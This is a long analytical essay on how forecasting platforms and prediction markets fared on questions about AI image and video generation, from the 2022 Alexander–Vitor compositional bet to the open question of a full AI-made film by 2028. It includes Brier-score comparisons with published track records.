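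These dates were much too early for publicly available tools. No public text-to-video model existed at the start of 2023, according to *Why 2023 Was AI Video’s Breakout Year*, an overview from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (Moore, 2024). A year later, dozens of products were in use, but most made clips of three or four seconds. The question's title doesn't mention public access, though, so an unreleased research model might also have counted.

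In August 2025, more than three and a half years after forecasting had closed, the question was still unresolved. Google's Veo 3 made eight-second clips at the time, so anyone could join fifteen of them into a two-minute video. Whether such a video would count as the work of "a generative model", and how realistic it would have to look, are matters of interpretation. Neither point would have seemed pressing in 2019, when researchers were making blurry clips of about a second. The question is scheduled to be resolved in January 2031.

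Metaculus' *When will credible sources reveal the existence of something similar to DALL-E* (2021) asked about a model "significantly bigger" than OpenAI's first image generator. The question opened in May 2021 and was still open in July 2025, when the median forecast was 11 December 2024. The upper quartile was 9 August 2025, so about 70% of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Either many of the 74 forecasters had stopped updating, or they believed such a model existed but an administrator had not yet said so.

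Model size proved a less reliable measure of progress than it had seemed in 2021. The original DALL-E had 12 billion parameters, while DALL-E 2 drew far better with about 3.5 billion. Google's Parti had 20 billion, perhaps not significantly more than the original DALL-E. OpenAI then stopped publishing the sizes of its image generators, so credible sources had less to report. A forecaster who correctly expected much better pictures by 2025 could therefore have got this question wrong.

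### Ten seconds of video, and a neon sign

Alexander's contest for 2023 included a simpler video question, which was whether a text-to-video model would make clips at least ten seconds long that year. The clips did not have to be good. In mid-February, one trader spent 1,000 units of Manifold's play money on Yes, which moved the price to 85%. The trader put the chance in the low nineties, close to the Metaculus forecast, and thought the main risk was that Alexander would reject the clips as not good enough.

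The question resolved Yes. The trader later described the year's generated videos as disappointing and rather useless, but had no doubt that they counted. Ten seconds was about three times as long as a typical product's clips, so the outcome depended on the best systems, not the average one. Forecasters were about as confident here as on the Alexander–Vitor question in the same contest, but this time anyone could check the main condition by timing a clip.

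Manifold's *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023), which opened on 16 March 2023, had an even more exact test. Its creator promised to ask Midjourney five times for an overgrown concrete building with a large neon sign that says "Pizza". At least ten of the twenty resulting images had to spell the word correctly. On the opening day, one image spelled it correctly.

If one correct image in twenty had been enough, Midjourney would have passed before trading began. The market required ten, which made it a test of reliability. A generator that spelled the word correctly half the time would pass a single test 59% of the time, and one that spelled it correctly 5% of the time would have almost no chance.

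A Yes was easier to reach because the author could test as often as once a day and would resolve the market early after any success. A generator with a 30% success rate has only a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 77% chance of passing at least one of thirty daily tests. In practice this made no difference, as the score was still one in twenty when somebody repeated the test later in the year.

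DeepFloyd IF, which traders had been discussing since the summer, could already write short signs. DALL-E 3 could too when given this exact prompt, though it sometimes misspelled the sign when allowed to expand the prompt first. Traders knew that Midjourney's head, David Holz, had told users that the feature worked internally and that the company was still deciding whether to include it in the next version. One purchase of No shares that autumn moved the price from 39% to 36%.

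The market resolved No on 2 December. ForkLog's *Midjourney’s new V6 can generate meaningful text* (2023) reported that on 21 December Midjourney announced a public test of version 6, with much better prompt understanding and the ability to draw text. One trader saw the market as an example of Manifold's bias towards optimism about AI. Others replied that the technology had existed for months and that the market had really been about one company's release schedule. The market's creator agreed, and admitted basing the deadline on vague estimates of development time.

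The same user also asked on Manifold whether a new generator with accurate text would attract more interest, measured by Google search data, than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had at their peaks. The question, *A new image generation system comes out which has accurate text generation*, included a graph of the peaks to beat. After Midjourney reached a higher peak in April 2023, traders asked whether the old peak or the new one counted, and whether to use American or worldwide searches. They also pointed out that people looking for GPT-4o's pictures would probably search for "ChatGPT", which has many other uses. The question's author called these tough questions and hoped the answer would become obvious.

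### An AI-made film on a streaming service

In *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix, Hulu, Disney+* (2023), the forecasting site INFER, now the RAND Forecasting Initiative, asked its users whether a major streaming service would release an AI-generated film or episode before 1 September 2023. The question covered Netflix, Hulu, Disney+, Max, Apple TV+ and Amazon Prime, and users had eleven weeks to consider it. The work had to last at least twenty minutes, and credits, statements by its makers or reputable news reports would establish how it was made.

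The question's rules covered borderline cases. Real footage that an AI system had transformed would count, as would a series of still images if text-to-video software had produced it. Films that only used AI-generated backgrounds, or that an AI had written but people had filmed in the usual way, would not count.

After Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* arrived on Disney+ with opening credits made by AI, the site explained on 30 June that the existing criteria excluded it. One hundred people made 278 forecasts. The question ran to its deadline with the crowd's final forecast at 1%, so the answer was evidently No. That forecast is little evidence of foresight, because by late August it was obvious that no such film was coming.

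### When is a model released?

Soon after DALL-E 3 appeared in the autumn of 2023, Manifold hosted the market *Will OpenAI release an image model better than DALL-E 3 in 2024?* To resolve Yes, it required a new OpenAI model that the company and commentators generally considered better over a broad range of prompts. Someone with a new account and a credit card had to be able to use the model in at least one country. The model didn't need to have the DALL-E name.

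Just after OpenAI showed Sora, its video generator, a trader asked whether a video model counted as an image model, since a still from a video is a picture. The market's creator thought it would be tidier to exclude video but unfair if Sora's frames really were better, and ruled that video models counted. However, nearly every frame had to beat DALL-E 3, not just the best one, and in styles other than photorealism too.

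The Manifold market stood at 85% on 20 September 2024, with only 31 traders, and resolved No on 1 January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator twelve weeks later. The company had shown examples of the generator's images in May 2024, so traders had good reason to think a better model existed, but they were wrong about when the public would get it.

Sora itself caused a stranger problem. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024) opened on 16 April 2024. OpenAI launched Sora for paying ChatGPT users that December, and OpenAI's *Sora System Card* describes the restrictions that applied at launch, such as limiting access to adults. But the Metaculus question stayed open, and the forecasts moved later and later:

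- An early version shows a median of 9 February 2025, from 15 forecasters.
- In July 2025 the median was 11 July 2025, from 20 forecasters.
- In October 2025 the estimate was later than 30 December 2025, from 21 forecasters.

Forecasters may not have counted a launch for subscribers in some countries as a public release, or the question, which had 21 forecasters, may have gotten too little attention. Either way, the later medians can't be read as estimates of when people would be able to use Sora, because many already could.

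Polymarket, where people bet real money, had a question with clearer criteria. According to Struct's *OpenAI Sora public release in 2024*, an open beta or an open rolling waitlist would count as a public release, but a closed beta would not. The main source for resolving the question was official information from OpenAI, backed by a consensus of credible reporting. The December launch appears to meet those terms. The question attracted 368 traders and $121,000 in trading volume.

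A later Manifold market was on whether DALL-E 4 would be able to generate an image with 10 English words without mistakes at least half the time. The test would use the first ten words of a news article. If OpenAI gave DALL-E 3's successor another name, the test would apply to that model. Without this rule, GPT-4o's image generator could have caused another dispute. If no successor appeared by October 2028, the market would have no result.

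### Animals in motion

Most of these questions could be answered without judging what a generator understands. An exception was Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?*, whose creator said the question was, in spirit, about whether AI "seems to have a world model of how animals look and move". Vitor had blamed DALL-E 2's mistakes on the lack of such a model.

The video had to show five seconds of a single animal doing something more demanding than walking or sitting down, such as a snake slithering or a cheetah turning sharply. It had to be good enough that, in a compilation of twenty clips presented as real footage, fewer than 10% of attentive viewers would suspect it. More than one example was required, but the examples could be the best of many attempts. The author argued that a model could fail ninety-nine times in a hundred and still be useful to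 a film studio, and that frequent failure doesn't rule out understanding.

A trader pointed out a loophole. Someone could train a model to reproduce one real video of a dog whatever the prompt, and the result would be perfectly realistic. The author added a rule that the footage must be new, but admitted that this would be hard to check when companies keep their training data secret. Marcus had raised the same problem for still images, with the fox wearing lipstick.

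After OpenAI's Sora preview in February 2024, the price on Manifold reached 93%. The market's author, who had promised not to trade, said this was too high. In one sample clip, a walking cat took two steps in a row with the same foot. In another, a dalmatian passed through a set of blinds. None of the Sora clips came close enough to count. The price had fallen to 66% by 20 September and was 48% in mid-December. The market resolved No on 31 December.

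The author then opened a copy with a deadline a year later, Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* As the deadline passed, traders posted dozens of links, many to clips from Sora's successor. The author went through a few of them:

- A dalmatian on an obstacle course moved its legs through solid objects.
- A wildlife film made with Google's Veo 3.1 had some of the best movement so far, but nearly all of it was walking.
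- A whale jumped for less than five seconds, with fins that looked too stiff.
- A snow leopard leapt convincingly onto a mountain goat, but the goat moved like a rag doll.
- A snake in a desert came closest, but its movement was slow, simple and probably too short.

This market also resolved No, on 30 January 2026. Some traders thought the Sora clips were clearly good enough, while one who had bet on No thought AI was close but not there yet.

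The verdict shows that nobody submitted clips that satisfied the author, but it doesn't show that no system could make them. The author did not watch every link and asked traders to send fewer and better examples. Nobody ran the test with twenty clips and a panel of viewers. That test would also have needed a comparison with real footage, because by 2026 many people suspected genuine videos of being fake, and even footage of a real whale might not have stayed under 10%.

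### Chessboards and leaderboards

A chessboard at the start of a game is a hard test of composition because all 32 pieces must be on the right squares. Manifold's *Will AI be able to generate correct images of a chess game* in 2024 required five correct images out of twenty, with correctly coloured squares and no extra pieces. Manifold's *Will an AI image generation model successfully generate a proper chess board* by 31 July 2025 required nine out of ten from a single text prompt, with no further processing. Its creator excluded systems built for chess and later ruled out prompts that included a picture of a board.

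A generator needs to get about 23% of its images right for an even chance of passing the 2024 test, and about 84% for the 2025 test. The higher standard is hard to meet because each image has 32 parts. If a generator places each part correctly 99% of the time, independently, it will get all 32 right in 72% of its images. It is then almost certain to pass the 2024 test but has only a 19% chance of passing the 2025 one. The market on the 2025 test stood at 15% on 12 July 2025 and at 12% on Manifold ten days later. GPT-4o had met the terms of the Alexander–Vitor bet only weeks before, so traders evidently did not take that as a sign that image generators could now arrange anything.

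A broader question comes closer to the strong claim that generators can follow any prompt. Manifold's *Instant deepfakes of anyone (doing anything) by the end of 2027?* asks whether people will be able to make "basically any photo" from a description and sample pictures of the people in it. The photo has to be believable at a glance but doesn't have to fool a forensic examiner. The market traded at 72% in July 2025. Its creator trades in it and has promised to be open about that, whereas the creator of the animal markets refused to trade because the rulings would be partly subjective.

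By 2026, public leaderboards settled some questions without a human judge. A leaderboard makes the ruling quick and hard to dispute, even if it partly measures taste. One such question on Polymarket asked whether the company Recraft would have the best image generator at the end of September. Orrery's *Will Recraft have the best Text-to-Image AI at the end of September* showed a price of 6 cents, but the price was unreliable because the market had only $309 in liquidity, the money available to trade against. Orrery's *Will MiniMax have the best Text-to-Video AI at the end of September* listed a similar question on video with even less liquidity.

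### A film from a single prompt by 2028

The largest of these markets is still open. In early 2023, Alexander asked Manifold's users whether an AI would be able to make a full-length film on request. The market had 4,463 traders by June 2026.

The terms of Manifold's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full* give a sample request: "make me a 120 minute Star Trek / Star Wars crossover". The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production. It doesn't have to pass a full Turing test, so viewers may be able to tell a machine made it, "as long as it's pretty good". The system can be private if somebody has confirmed it exists.

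| Date | Price of Yes | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2024 | about 30% | One large holder had sold out around the new year |
| Mid-February 2024 | about 40% | OpenAI previewed Sora |
| May 2025 | 38% | Google released Veo 3 |
| April 2026 | 26% | OpenAI was closing Sora |
| June 2026 | 32% | |

The first two prices come from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), where Alexander wondered why the price had dropped so much over the winter. A commenter explained that one user had left Manifold and sold all their shares, so some of the rise in February may have been a recovery from that sale. The thread also included a more general warning that nobody knows what films will look like in 2028, so traders are partly guessing what other traders will guess.

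In May 2025 the price on Manifold hardly moved when Veo 3 came out with sound and much better pictures. One trader took this as a sign of good calibration, since the earlier price already reflected such progress. Another replied that the evidence was far too thin. The price could have stayed steady because traders were well informed or because they weren't paying attention.

In March 2026, OpenAI weakened the case for Yes by deciding to close the Sora app and its developer version and to drop the planned video feature in ChatGPT. Some traders concluded that a leading laboratory no longer thought long video worth the computing power. Others pointed out that a free video app is expensive to run and that OpenAI had not said it was ending its research. An account marked as a bot, which estimated the probability of Yes at 12–15%, bought No when the market was at 28.5%. It argued that acting, pacing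 and a coherent two-hour plot require different abilities from making a good clip.

#### What the judge will have to decide

Alexander wrote the question and will rule on it, and other Manifold users have opened markets on how he will rule. The most obvious difficulty is deciding what "high quality" means. A large holder of No shares told readers of Astral Codex Ten that it should mean any film in any style at a studio's standard, and that a film should fail if its characters' haircuts change from scene to scene. In May 2025, one trader thought it was enough for the film to be coherent and watchable. Another wanted something that seemed like a real movie, even if some of its camera shots were recognizably typical of AI. The question supports both readings because it uses both "pretty good" and "comparable to a big-budget studio film", which is a much higher standard.

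A companion market on Manifold, *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie*, suggests how much the standard matters. Its benchmark is *The Room*, a famously bad film from 2003. The AI's movie must have a minimally coherent plot, and people must be able to sit through all of it without too much pain. This market stood at 68% in September 2024, and the main market was not close to that on any date in the table.

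The phrase "to a prompt" is at least as ambiguous. A prompt can now be long enough to hold a complete screenplay, and traders disagreed about whether supplying one would be cheating. Most who commented thought the AI should write its own script from a short request, as in the Star Trek example. Traders also asked about a program such as Claude Code, which could write the script, use a video generator to make clips and edit them together. One trader proposed allowing any collection of models if a person could use it to make one film with 20 seconds of prompting, or a thousand films with 20,000 seconds.

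Another Manifold market avoids some of this by limiting the prompt to 2,048 characters and barring humans from joining the scenes or picking the best next one. Alexander's terms contain no such rules. They also don't specify how many films the system may make before somebody finds a good one, which was the central weakness of the best-of-ten rule in his bet with Vitor, and they don't require success on more than one request. Because a system might manage some films and not others, Manifold's *In 2030, which of the following prompts will an AI be able* to follow lets users add prompts and bet on each separately.

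#### Why length is hard

Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* explains why long videos are hard to generate. Sora compressed a video, cut it into frames, divided the frames into small cubes and coordinated all the cubes with one another. If the model compares every pair of cubes, the computation grows with the square of the video's length. A two-hour film is 900 times as long as an eight-second clip, so it has about 810,000 times as many pairs.

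One way around this is to generate a few frames at a time, so the computer handles only a small part of the video at each step. Tianwei Yin, who helped develop such a method, expected five-minute videos within about a year and hour-long ones not long after. Some Manifold traders argued that videos get easier to extend as they get longer. They reasoned that a model has to learn a lot of physics to get from a tenth of a second to a whole second, but little more to get from ninety minutes to two hours.

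The other way is to make hundreds of short clips and join them. In February 2024, Alexander described how GPT-4 could write a plot summary, expand it into a hundred-point outline and then into a hundred one-minute scenes, each of which Sora would turn into a clip. He thought this needed only incremental improvements. A reader who had spent several weeks trying to get a consistent detective plot out of GPT-4 disagreed, saying that the model left out clues and causes and couldn't even retell the first Harry Potter story without large gaps.

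Joining more clips also raises the chance of an error, just as adding details to a prompt does. If each of 900 clips independently had a 99% chance of containing no serious error, only about one film in 8,500 would be free of them. For half of films to be free of serious errors, each clip would need a 99.92% chance. These figures assume no corrections, but a system can check its clips and replace the bad ones.

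A hobbyist tried the method with corrections in July 2026. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* describes an adaptation of William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in charge of eleven other models. The film runs about 108 minutes and consists of 849 clips, with another 5,509 left unused. All the footage, used and unused, would have cost about $5,100 at the price of one of the video generators.

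The film's maker called the result a failure. Many of the faults also occur in generated still images. The video model often confused left and right, rarely followed instructions to leave something out, and gave lines of dialogue to the wrong character. Shots that failed once were also much more likely to fail again, so retries helped less than they would have if attempts were independent. Even a successful film would not have counted as made "to a prompt", because the maker watched each version and typically wrote about 400 lines of complaints. The maker expects all these problems to be fixed by the end of 2027.

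Companies have produced more polished films with more human help. *The Cully Hill Boys*, a 110-minute comedy from the start-up Higgsfield AI, cost $2 million and took four weeks to make, according to Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026). The reviewer thought its best feature was the writing, which was done by a human screenwriter. TheWrap's *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* reported that a single shot in the company's films can require instructions about characters, lighting, camera movement and continuity. Films of the required length exist, but none of these was made with twenty seconds of prompting.

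#### How other forecasts compare

In February 2024, Alexander wrote that Metaculus asked the same question and forecast 2030. A reader pointed out that the Metaculus question required AI to create all the pictures and sound but let people supply the script and edit the result. On that reading, the Metaculus question would allow a screenwriter like the one who worked on the Higgsfield comedy, which would fail Alexander's test for having one.

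Two other Metaculus questions use an outside measure instead of the judge's taste. In March 2025, *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023) had a median of July 2030 and a lower quartile of July 2027. In October 2025, *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022), which concerns rankings on a popular streaming service, had a median of June 2029 and a lower quartile of January 2027. If the probability is spread evenly between each question's lower quartile and median, the forecasts imply chances of about 29% and 35% by the start of 2028. Both are close to Manifold's prices, although critics, streaming audiences and Alexander could easily reach different verdicts on the same film.

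FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts and was founded by former Metaculus staff, was more pessimistic in mid-2026. Its *By early 2028 (January 1, 2028), will an AI system be able* (2026) calls a Yes "highly improbable". It notes that the leading generators still made single clips of about 8 to 20 seconds, that the first feature-length AI films had needed thousands of manual attempts, and that reviewers had complained of nonsensical plots and awkward dialogue. Film-makers also want tools they can direct, so companies have less reason to build a system that does everything from one sentence.

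Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions' terms. FutureSearch set a minimum of 90 minutes, a deadline of 1 January 2028 and a standard that includes "zero-defect continuity", which few studio films would meet. Alexander's question has none of these terms. Its deadline of "early 2028" could give a system several more months, and its standard of "pretty good" allows for minor continuity errors.

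FutureSearch thought the most likely way for the market to resolve Yes was a private demonstration in which a large laboratory uses a language model to plan the film and control separate generators for pictures, voices and music. Alexander's terms allow this, so he might have to rule on a system that neither he nor the traders could use, with no independent way to find out how many failed films came before the one shown.

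## How accurate the forecasts were

The table below scores nine yes-or-no questions about AI-made images and video. Only one resolved Yes. Six of the questions date from 2023 and 2024. The other three belong to an older series that began with Metaculus' *A is in the I of the beholder #1*, subtitled "Wait, is this video for real?". Its sequels, *A is in the I of the beholder #2* and *A is in the I of the beholder #3* (both 2016), were about realism and beauty.

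| Question | Platform and date | Probability of Yes | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI video that looks real | Metaculus, probably 2016 | 63% | No | 0.40 |
| Very realistic AI | Metaculus, 2016 | 41% | No | 0.17 |
| Beautiful AI | Metaculus, 2016 | 48% | No | 0.23 |
| Image model wins the bet in 2023 | Metaculus, probably December 2023 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Image model wins the bet in 2023 | Manifold, February 2023 | 71% | No | 0.50 |
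| Image model wins the bet in 2023 | Manifold, January 2024 | 62% | No | 0.38 |
| Ten-second text-to-video in 2023 | Manifold, February 2023 | 85% | Yes | 0.02 |
| Ten-second text-to-video in 2023 | Manifold, last price | 95% | Yes | 0.003 |
| AI film on a big streaming service by September 2023 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, at the close | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Midjourney spells "Pizza" by December 2023 | Manifold, autumn 2023 | 36% | No | 0.13 |
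| OpenAI releases a better model than DALL-E 3 in 2024 | Manifold, September 2024 | 85% | No | 0.72 |
| Realistic animal video before 2025 | Manifold, February 2024 | 93% | No | 0.86 |
| Realistic animal video before 2025 | Manifold, September 2024 | 66% | No | 0.44 |
| Realistic animal video before 2025 | Manifold, December 2024 | 48% | No | 0.23 |

The forecasters' average Brier score is 0.25 if each of the nine questions counts once, at its latest probability, with Manifold's 62% used for the bet. Answering 50% every time would give the same score. Using the least accurate probability for each question raises the average to 0.37. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have done better, scoring 0.13, by entering 30%, the usual rate of Yes on Metaculus, for all nine questions.

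Forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of Yes. Their latest probabilities add up to 4.8 expected Yes outcomes, but only one happened. If the probabilities had been right and the outcomes independent, the chance of one or fewer Yes outcomes would have been about 0.3%. Without the 2016 series, the expected number is 3.3 and the chance is about 3%.

On the 2016 video question, the Metaculus median got a baseline score of −56.8, while a constant forecast of 50% would have scored zero. But its peer score was 46.5, far above the average user's, so at least some users must have been much more confident of a Yes than the median was.

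### Questions about dates

Metaculus users' final median forecast for a realistic two-minute video was January 2023. A year later, most public text-to-video products still made clips of only three or four seconds, so for public tools the median was at least a year too early. The exact error is unknown because Metaculus had not ruled on the question by August 2025 and an unreleased model might have counted.

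The question about a much bigger DALL-E can't be scored either, because it has no confirmed event date to compare with the December 2024 median. In July 2025, Metaculus users still gave a 12% chance to dates after March 2026.

The forecast for Sora's public release was an exception to the general optimism. In October 2024, the 15 people forecasting it on Metaculus had a median date of 9 February 2025, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 22 December 2024 to 11 May 2025. OpenAI launched Sora for paying users in December 2024, so if that counts as a public release, the median was about two months too late.

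The two questions about successful AI-made films have medians in 2029 and 2030, so nobody can score them yet.

### Technology, release dates and rulings

Two of the yes-or-no questions depended on when a company would release something it probably already had. Midjourney missed the "Pizza" deadline by about three weeks, and OpenAI missed the end-of-2024 deadline by twelve weeks. Traders gave Midjourney a 36% chance of meeting its deadline, correctly favoring a miss, but were badly wrong in giving OpenAI an 85% chance.

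Forecasts on the 2023 question about the bet were off partly because forecasters misjudged the technology and partly because they couldn't be sure how Chen would rule. DALL-E 3 never came close on the llama or raven prompts, so anyone who thought the prompts were easy was wrong. But if Chen had counted the floating fox as held, Metaculus would have scored 0.01 instead of 0.81, and Manifold 0.14 instead of 0.38.

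Few other questions in Alexander's contest stayed uncertain for so long. Among 38 of the contest's markets on Manifold, this was the only one with a last price between 20% and 80%. In most of the others, events had made the answer fairly obvious before the official ruling. In this one, the deadline had passed and traders were waiting for one person to judge the images.

The animal market looks more like an error about the technology, since traders raised the probability to 93% based on flawed Sora clips, and even another year was not enough for a Yes. However, both rulings depended on the author's visual judgment.

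Two small changes would have improved the average score from 0.25 to 0.15: Chen accepting the fox, and OpenAI releasing its generator twelve weeks earlier. The table is therefore fair evidence that forecasters overestimated the chance of Yes, but weak evidence that they misunderstood what image generators could do. They were often right that image generators would achieve a feat, but wrong about whether it would happen by the deadline, in the named product and to the judge's satisfaction.

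### A small and lopsided sample

Nine questions are a very small sample, and their outcomes are related because three belong to one series and several others depended on how quickly OpenAI and its competitors released products. People also tend to write questions about feats that seem close, often just after an impressive demonstration. The market on a successor to DALL-E 3, for example, opened soon after DALL-E 3 came out. More questions about feats that were obviously years away would have added easy No outcomes and lowered the average scores.

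The scores also depend heavily on the date of each probability. The animal market's score is 0.86 using its February 2024 probability and 0.23 using its December 2024 one. Leaving out the film forecast of 1%, which dates from when the question closed, raises the average score to 0.28.

Manifold's play money gives traders less reason to correct a bad price than real money would, although its users did well across Alexander's whole contest. Long-running markets also tie up funds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who bet No on the 2023 image question, describes in *2023 Prediction Evaluations* buying 100 units of No on another event he thought very unlikely. He earned 4 units on them by the end of the year, which he called "trading at interest rate", so he had little reason to buy more.

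The same problem affects Manifold's market on a full AI-made film by early 2028, which stood at 32% in June 2026. A trader who thought the true chance was 25% could buy No at 68 cents and expect 75 cents back on average. That return of about 10% takes more than a year and a half to collect, so small mispricings can last for years.

Tied-up funds do not explain the worst scores in the table. The animal market stayed at 93% Yes because few traders thought No had much chance. At that price, a No share costs 7 cents and pays a dollar if the market resolves No, so even a trader who gave No only a 20% chance would expect to nearly triple the money.

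### How platforms did on AI questions in general

Published track records cover more questions, and their results are more mixed. In 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collected 259 Metaculus questions on AI for *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*. He used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious. On 41 resolved questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, the Brier score was 0.203. The forecasts implied about 17.5 Yes outcomes, but there were 11.

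If the forecasts had been right and the outcomes independent, there would have been about a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. Dillon considered this weak evidence of optimism because AI progress tends to speed up or slow down on many questions at once. Half of these questions ran for 77 days or less, so they provide little evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

Some of his questions failed for reasons unrelated to the systems' ability. Scores on some tasks did not improve as expected, apparently because nobody had tried to improve them. In another case, a system met the technical requirements, but the question also required its makers to submit it to a journal, and they had not. The Midjourney and Sora questions had similar problems.

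Dillon also found that forecasts of numbers were too confident. On 16 such questions, only two results fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, when eight would be expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Eight results showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower. He warned against judging date forecasts only by the questions that had resolved, since questions resolve sooner when the event happens early. In six of the seven resolved date questions, the event had happened earlier than forecast, but 34 others were still open. Of the five events that forecasters thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then, two had.

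In 2023 Metaculus published its own analysis, by Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred. It covered 64 yes-or-no questions on AI and 88 about quantities or dates, with scores averaged over the time each question was open. On the yes-or-no questions, the community prediction scored 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. For the questions about quantities or dates, the analysts averaged the Brier scores of every possible question of the form "will it be below x?" The community prediction scored 0.096 on this measure, while treating all values as equally likely scored 0.172.

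Metaculus was responding to an earlier claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", which was based on a smaller sample with a score of 0.237. The company had an obvious interest in the result, but its argument is sound. On a question with true probability p, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is above 0.207 when p is between about 30% and 70%. In the analysts' simulation, perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The AI questions may just have been harder than the site's other questions, which have a much lower average score.

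In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament from Metaculus, with prize money and mostly numerical questions. Javier Prieto analysed 69 of its 111 questions in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). The forecasts showed no overall bias in either direction, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of publications. Some of the largest surprises involved image benchmarks. About 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform guess. This is better than it sounds, because, as a Metaculus employee pointed out, even a forecast that gave the correct odds for the sum of two dice would do so only two-thirds of the time.

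Forecasters in a separate 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress by much more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments, gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI outcomes that later happened. Experts gave them 24.6%. One outcome was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it 2.3% and experts gave it 8.6%. Four outcomes are a small sample, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, some of which were about climate and nuclear weapons.

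Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* names one exception among the benchmarks, the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny.

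Forecasters seem to be too cautious about scores on established tests and too confident that a particular event will happen by a particular date. Most of the image and video questions were about events with deadlines, so the forecasters' lean towards Yes fits Dillon's result. The average of 0.25 on these questions is worse than the 0.20 to 0.21 for AI questions in general, but with only nine questions the difference could easily be chance. Forecasts of the best score on a fixed set of compositional prompts might have been too low instead.

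This tendency may not be specific to AI. Mowshowitz won 30 of his 42 bets on Alexander's 2023 questions, and did especially well when he bet against events the market already considered unlikely. He thought people generally expect too much change within a year, though he also assumed he had been lucky.

### The people who named a date

The accuracy of the individual forecasts depends on when a generator first passed three of the five prompts. Alexander judged that Imagen 3 did so in a December 2024 test. The first undisputed success was by GPT-4o's generator, released in March 2025.

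| Date | Forecaster | Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Alexander | A few months of research might solve most of the problems | 31 to 34 months until three prompts passed |
| June 2022 | Alexander | A DALL-E 3 within a year or two would solve them all | It arrived after 16 months and passed two prompts |
| June 2022 | Alexander | Three prompts by June 2025, at even odds | Correct |
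| June 2022 | Vitor | Fewer than three by June 2025, at even odds | Wrong |
| September 2022 | Vitor | Defeat probably only "a few months" away | 27 to 30 months |
| September 2022 | Commenter from Stability AI | All five within three to six months | About 30 months |
| January 2024 | Chen | Alexander would win by 2025 | Correct, with some doubt about the date |

Everyone who predicted success within months was far too early, including Vitor, who was initially the sceptic. Alexander won his bet because its deadline was much later than his own best guess. If GPT-4o's release is the right date for the win, he had about ten weeks left of the three years.

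Neither man stated a probability for the bet. By accepting even odds, Alexander implied that he had at least a 50% chance of winning, and Vitor implied that Alexander had at most a 50% chance. Alexander's Brier score would therefore be 0.25 or better, and Vitor's 0.25 or worse. Vitor later said that Alexander would have lost a two-year bet, which is consistent with the record, since no known test before June 2024 produced three passes.

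Chen's forecast was the easiest to make, because DALL-E 3 was already only one prompt short of winning the bet for Alexander, who had seventeen months left. Chen wrote in his verdict that he was "still confident the bet will be won by 2025". He was right if he meant by the deadline in June 2025, but if he meant before 2025 began, he was right only by Alexander's scoring of Imagen 3, which no independent judge confirmed.
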